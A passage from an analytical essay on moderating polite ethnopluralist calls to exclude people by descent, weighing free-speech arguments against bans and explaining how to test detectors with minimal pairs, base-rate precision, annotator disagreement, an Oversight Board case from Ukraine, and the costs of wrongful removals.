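Opponents of a ban on right-to-difference arguments point out that voters decide immigration policy. Every state excludes some people, and many consider descent when granting citizenship, so a rule against advocating exclusion by descent affects a subject that citizens must be able to debate. If C is wrong, they say, its critics should show that people do not inherit their culture and that mixing does not destroy it. They add that readers who never encounter C will not learn how to answer it.

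A ban also gives moderators power over ambiguous statements, and they have used such power badly. In 2023 The Intercept obtained internal documents in which Meta acknowledged that its policy on dangerous organisations had censored more speech than intended. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-speech organisation, has traced how platforms' hate-speech rules expanded. TikTok's first traceable guidelines, from January 2020, contained one general sentence about incitement to hatred, which listed "culture" as a protected characteristic. Later that month TikTok replaced it with a much longer policy covering attacks, slurs and hateful ideologies. The longer policy was not necessarily broader, since details can also limit moderators' discretion. The 2025 guidelines do not list "culture" as a protected characteristic.

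When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the changes of January 2025, he used mistakes in enforcement to support both more cautious filters and a narrower ban. He said that even if filters wrongly censored just 1% of posts, "that's millions of people", as quoted by The Blaze, a conservative American outlet. This is a good reason to make filters more cautious, but it does not justify changing the rules, because a narrower ban also allows posts that the filters had been removing correctly.

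Ethnopluralists can also use a ban for retorsion. If a platform removes a post that defends European identity but leaves up text D, they can claim that only Europeans are denied a right to difference. The platform could answer that D doesn't ask anyone to leave. That answer is convincing only if the rule actually targets demands that people leave and moderators apply it to everyone, including members of minorities.

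The usual reply to the free-expression argument is that hate speech also damages public debate. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that members of minorities need an assurance that others accept them as equal members of society. Posts that demand their removal weaken this assurance even if no violence follows. The woman from Lyon whose grandparents came from Algeria can't debate C on equal terms with its author, because they would be debating whether she may stay. Unlike a proposal about admitting newcomers, C calls on the state to withdraw membership from people who already have it, which is why German courts regard such demands as a violation of human dignity.

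However, Waldron's argument doesn't clearly support a ban on C. He defends hate-speech laws partly because many prohibit abusive expression but still let people lawfully express roughly the same opinion in moderate terms. The New Right's vocabulary might be an example of such moderate terms. A supporter of prohibition has to argue that proposing to remove citizens because of their ancestry threatens their standing, however polite the wording. This claim is stronger than Waldron's, and it makes careful limits on the rule more important.

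A rule limited to demands that target people by descent and offer them no exemption would not cover E, Miller's case for immigration control, or criticism of religious practices. It would not satisfy someone who thinks C belongs in democratic debate. Platform rules, unlike criminal laws, can limit a post's reach without banning it. Under an approach like TikTok's, people who look for C could still find it, but the platform would not recommend it to anyone else. Its author would lose most of the potential audience and might not notice. In the European Union, the DSA addresses this by requiring platforms to give reasons for demoting a post as well as for removing it.

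## How should a detector be tested, and what do its mistakes cost?

A platform that banned demands to exclude people because of their descent would still have to test whether its software applies the rule correctly. No published dataset labels right-to-difference arguments separately, so testers would have to create their own dataset. A post's vocabulary and its conclusion are usually correlated, so the test has to vary each while holding the other fixed.

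### Changing one thing at a time

The first series of texts makes the same demand in different words. Texts A, B and C already express it in terms of abuse, biology and cultural difference, and a fourth could use administrative language: "The ministry should fund the return of all residents of [group] descent, whatever their nationality." All four break the rule, so if a detector flags A but not C, its result depends on the wording.

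In the second series, testers could keep C's first two sentences but change the conclusion to "The schools should teach both languages, including to those who were born here, so that each people can remain itself." Nobody has to leave in this version, so it doesn't break the rule, although many readers will dislike its claim that mixing kills cultures. A detector that flags both versions, or neither, isn't responding to the demand that people leave.

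C and the version about schools form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one feature. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups. Experts take one test item and make several small edits, most of which change the correct answer. For example, a true statement about two dogs in a picture becomes false if "two" becomes "three". The edited items form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every item in the set right.

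Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Writing 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. They advise against checking a model's answers while writing, since the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failure. A detector that fails on C and its variants doesn't follow the rule, but one that passes might still fail on a variant nobody wrote.

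The test also needs harmless texts on the same subjects, which make up five of the nine groups below.

| Group of texts | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separatist demand, abusive | Text A | Flag |
| Separatist demand, biological | Text B | Flag |
| Separatist demand, right-to-difference framing | Text C | Flag |
| Separatist demand, administrative | "Fund the return of all residents of [group] descent" | Flag |
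| C's wording, harmless conclusion | The version about schools | Leave |
| Minority-rights claim | Text D | Leave |
| Policy argument | Text E | Leave |
| Quotation | A news report that quotes C | Leave |
| Criticism | Text F | Leave |

Testers should report a separate score for each group. If all nine groups are the same size, a filter that reacts only to slurs will get A and the five harmless groups right and average 67%, even though it misses every text like C. With 200 texts in a group, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That margin assumes the texts are independent, so it doesn't apply to 200 sentences made from one template.

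Pair scores also need careful interpretation. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines published pairs of texts in which someone edited one text to change its label. On one set of reviews, the model DeepSeek was right about 95.5% of the texts on one side of the pairs and 92.0% on the other. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have got both texts right in 87.9% of pairs. It got both right in 87.7%, so the pair score added almost nothing to the two separate scores.

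The pair score would add more if a detector ignored the conclusion entirely. Suppose the detector flags both texts in half of the pairs and neither text in the other half. It will be right about 50% of the texts like C and 50% of the harmless versions, but never about both texts in a pair. If its errors on the two kinds of text were unrelated, it would be right about both in 25% of pairs. Testers should therefore publish the pair score next to the figure they would expect from unrelated errors.

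### Who decides the correct answer

Experts on far-right discourse are well suited to write the texts and apply the rule, because they know which small changes matter. They also tend to agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts judging whether comments targeted somebody inappropriately reached a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for crowdworkers. But experts who share a theory may agree because of it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an earlier finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both are trained.

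A sensible design would have experts who did not write the texts label them under the rule, without seeing the intended answers. Their labels would show whether the detector follows the rule. Lay readers, including members of the groups the texts are about, would separately say whether they find each text hostile, which would show whether the rule matches what people object to.

Testers should also keep each annotator's answers, not only the majority answer. In Hakimi and colleagues' German TikTok study, one annotator marked 37% of the comments as hostile to immigrants, while the other five marked between 16% and 29%. The strict annotator mostly agreed with the others about clear-cut comments, but marked comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile at a rate 40 percentage points higher than theirs. They disagreed about the kind of policy argument that text E represents.

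The argument developed in French and German as well as English, so the test should cover at least those three languages. Native speakers should write the texts in each language, because translation may lose the associations of a word like *Leitkultur* or make a formal German essay read like a blunt English post.

### Why rare violations cause so many false alarms

A detector could do well on this test and still be unusable on a platform. Suppose 2,000 of one million posts are violations, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. It will catch 1,600 violations and flag 19,960 of the 998,000 harmless posts, so only about 7% of its 21,560 flags will be correct.

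In general, if *p* is the share of posts that violate the rule, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Better recall hardly improves precision, because even a detector that caught all 2,000 violations would have a precision of only 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate would improve it much more.

| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
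|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 19,960 | 7% |
| 1% | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 998 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 100 | 94% |

To reach 90% precision, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 5,600 harmless posts. Testers can't confirm such a low rate with a few hundred examples. They would need about 3,000 harmless posts, with none wrongly flagged, just to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

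The assumed rate of 2% is lower than any rate in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, where the five commercial services wrongly flagged between 3.3% and 58.4% of the harmless comments in the Civil Comments dataset. The rates on a whole platform may be lower than those in the audit, because ordinary posts about football or dinner are probably easier to classify than the comments in a test set.

Texts like C are also much rarer than hate speech in general. If there were 50 of them in the million posts, a specialised detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would find 40 and wrongly flag 1,000. The platform could reduce the wrong flags by first selecting posts about immigration and ethnic identity. If there were 20,000 of those, including all 50 violations, the same rates would produce only about 20 wrong flags. But harmless posts on these subjects resemble C more closely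 than posts about football do. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of them, there would be about 400 wrong flags, and precision would fall to 9%.

### Testing on an ordinary day's posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

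The team compared public classifiers, small language models and Perspective on these tweets, on academic datasets and on *HateCheck*. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It averaged 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hateful posts are rare among random tweets, and a detector that assigns scores at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts. But platforms face the same rarity, so the 9.4% figure is the most relevant.

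Results also varied by language. Perspective scored 37.7% on French tweets, 18.8% on German and 10.1% on English. Hate was rarer in the English tweets (0.4%) than in the German ones (1.0%), which may explain some of the gap between those two scores. The best systems averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

Many of the false alarms were insults unrelated to any group. Others were tweets that mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, the same problem that text F poses. One harmless tweet with a high score called emigration, not immigration, a catastrophe. The systems were more likely to miss hateful tweets that the annotators had disagreed about, and annotators would probably disagree about text C.

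Tonneau and colleagues estimated how much human review would make up for these errors. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would see only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. If they reviewed 10%, they would see 70% to 90% in most places but only 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. Platforms have private classifiers, user reports and account histories, so they may do better. The annotators looked for direct attacks, abuse, threats and the promotion of violence, a definition that might not cover C.

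### The Ukraine migration case

In April 2026 a Facebook user in Ukraine wrote a post in Russian about the country's shortage of workers. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, had said that Ukraine might ease its immigration rules to attract foreign workers, including Africans. The user mocked the public outrage at this and argued that Ukraine might need millions of migrants and would be lucky to get them. He blamed decades of bad economic policy for Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches".

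The Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) describes how Meta handled the post. About 76,000 people had viewed it, and three users had reported it. Meta's automated systems classified "cockroaches" as a violation of the ban on comparing people to animals. Meta removed the post, gave the account a strike and temporarily limited its features. When the user who posted it appealed, automated systems upheld the removal, and no human reviewed the post at any stage.

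The user then appealed to the Board, saying he had meant to support migrants and draw attention to the hostility they face. He also said Meta had penalised his account several times in recent years, always because of the same kind of mistake. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts concluded that the removal had been an error because the sentence described what some Ukrainians were doing, not what Ukrainians are like.

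The Oversight Board announced the case on 15 September 2026 and had not published a ruling by early December. It plans to examine how Meta handles contentious political subjects, including in languages other than English and in posts by journalists and commentators.

In the Oversight Board's earlier immigration cases, including *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) and the faked video of a Scottish councillor, Meta made the opposite mistake and left hateful posts up. A detector that relies on vocabulary would misclassify both the Ukrainian post, which argues for letting people in but contains a dehumanising word, and C, which argues for sending people away but contains only compliments.

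### Who bears the cost of wrong removals

Wrong removals fall heavily on the people hate-speech rules are meant to protect. In a field study of posts on a neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and other users disproportionately reported them. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a removal felt worse about the community and their place in it. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) mentions reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about experiencing racism. A test with only invented criticisms like F could miss this problem, so it should also include first-person accounts.

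Minority users also lose posts because of their dialect. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such annotators label the training data, the classifier can learn to treat the dialect as abusive.

*Policy Over Purpose* tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed way, such as to express pride or friendship, and most of the posts did. The systems agreed poorly with the community, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use,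 though its makers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

To test whether a clearer policy would help, the audit's researchers also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. On average, this lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model classified more harmless posts correctly but became more likely to miss real abuse. A platform that adds an exception for minority-rights claims or criticism of racism should therefore check that the exception doesn't also lower the scores of texts like C.

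### The cost of leaving such posts up

Research on the harm of online racism mostly covers broader categories than C. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* describes links between online racism, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts among Asian American, Pacific Islander and Black adults aged 18 to 29. Its definition of online racism includes subtle bias and seeing racism aimed at others. But it notes that people who already have suicidal thoughts may spend more time online, where they would see more racism, so the links don't prove that the posts caused the distress. *Coping with online racism* cites evidence that online racism accounts for some distress among minority adults that offline racism does not explain.

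Hostile posts may also discourage people from replying. *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024) describes an experiment in Romania that varied how hateful Facebook content about Roma people was and whether the comments below it were positive or negative, then measured how willing participants were to counter or support the content. The result, according to the paper's subtitle, was "a silencing effect". If polite separatist posts have a similar effect, opponents of removing them can't assume that somebody will reply.

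None of this research examines polite arguments for separation on their own. Being told to leave the country, as in text C, may upset a reader less than a slur would because the wording is courteous, or more because other people seem to take the argument seriously. An experiment could compare people's reactions to texts A and C.

### How certain a platform needs to be

Hartmann and colleagues list actions a platform can take besides deleting a post: warnings, age limits, temporary holds, blocking in particular countries and leaving the post out of recommendations. How certain the platform should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm from acting against a permitted post and *M* the harm from leaving a violating post alone. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

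If a platform considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a missed violation, it should remove a post only when it is at least 90% certain that the post violates the rule. If it considers an unnecessary human review only a ninth as bad as a missed violation, a 10% probability of a violation is enough to justify a review. Testing can't determine how bad each mistake is, because that is a moral and political judgement. These thresholds also require the detector's scores to be accurate probabilities on that platform, so that about 90% of the posts that score 0.9 violate the rule.

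| Response | Certainty needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Very high, after human review | Silences lawful political speech or criticism of racism |
| Reduced distribution | High | Author may not notice and so may not appeal |
| Human review | Low to moderate | Wastes reviewers' time; reviewers may share the detector's bias |
| Account-level assessment | Moderate to open an assessment, very high to disable an account | Repeated mistakes look like a pattern |
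| Research monitoring | Low for any one post, but the error rates must be known | Misleading statistics |

A detector with 7% precision isn't reliable enough to remove or demote posts on its own. It could still select posts for human review, if the platform has enough reviewers to read about 13 posts for each violation found. To find posts like C, it would also have to send reviewers some low-scoring posts about immigration.

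Reducing a post's distribution is milder than removing it, but a platform still shouldn't do it on weak evidence. A person should probably review the post first, and the platform should notify the author and allow an appeal everywhere, not only where the DSA requires it.

An account's history can help to interpret an ambiguous post. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, a user with 200 harmless posts will get about four flags, so an account with 40 flags on the same number of posts deserves a closer look. But this assumes that the errors are unrelated. A journalist who reports on the AfD or a campaigner who quotes racist posts may get 40 wrong flags for the same reason. The Ukrainian author complained of such a series of penalties. A person should therefore read the posts as well as count the flags.

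Meta's Oversight Board has begun to set standards for acting against whole accounts. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for fair appeals and clear information in its first ruling on permanent bans, in June 2026. The digital-rights organisation SMEX (2026) argued in a submission to the Board that Meta should prefer less intrusive measures, such as suspending some account features, and disable accounts only as a last resort. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a case about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. That account showed its sympathies far more openly than most ethnopluralists do.

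Some evidence suggests that action against accounts and communities works. *X under Musk's leadership* cites research that found followers of prominent offensive users posted less toxic content after the platform removed those users. Hate speech on Reddit fell after the site banned hateful communities, and warning pages reduced activity in others. These accounts and communities were openly offensive, so the results may not apply to a polite Identitarian account.

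Research monitoring doesn't affect any author, so researchers can tolerate many wrong flags if they know the error rates. They can correct the share of flagged posts with a formula:

share of violations = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 2.156% of the million posts. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.78 gives the true share, 0.2%. But if researchers believed the false-positive rate was 1.9%, they would get 0.33% and overestimate the problem by almost two thirds. A change in the news could cause the same kind of error even if the detector stayed the same. If a politician's remark about remigration set off thousands of critical posts, and the detector flagged many of them, a graph would show a false surge in racism. To guard against this, researchers would need people to label a new random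 sample of posts in each period.
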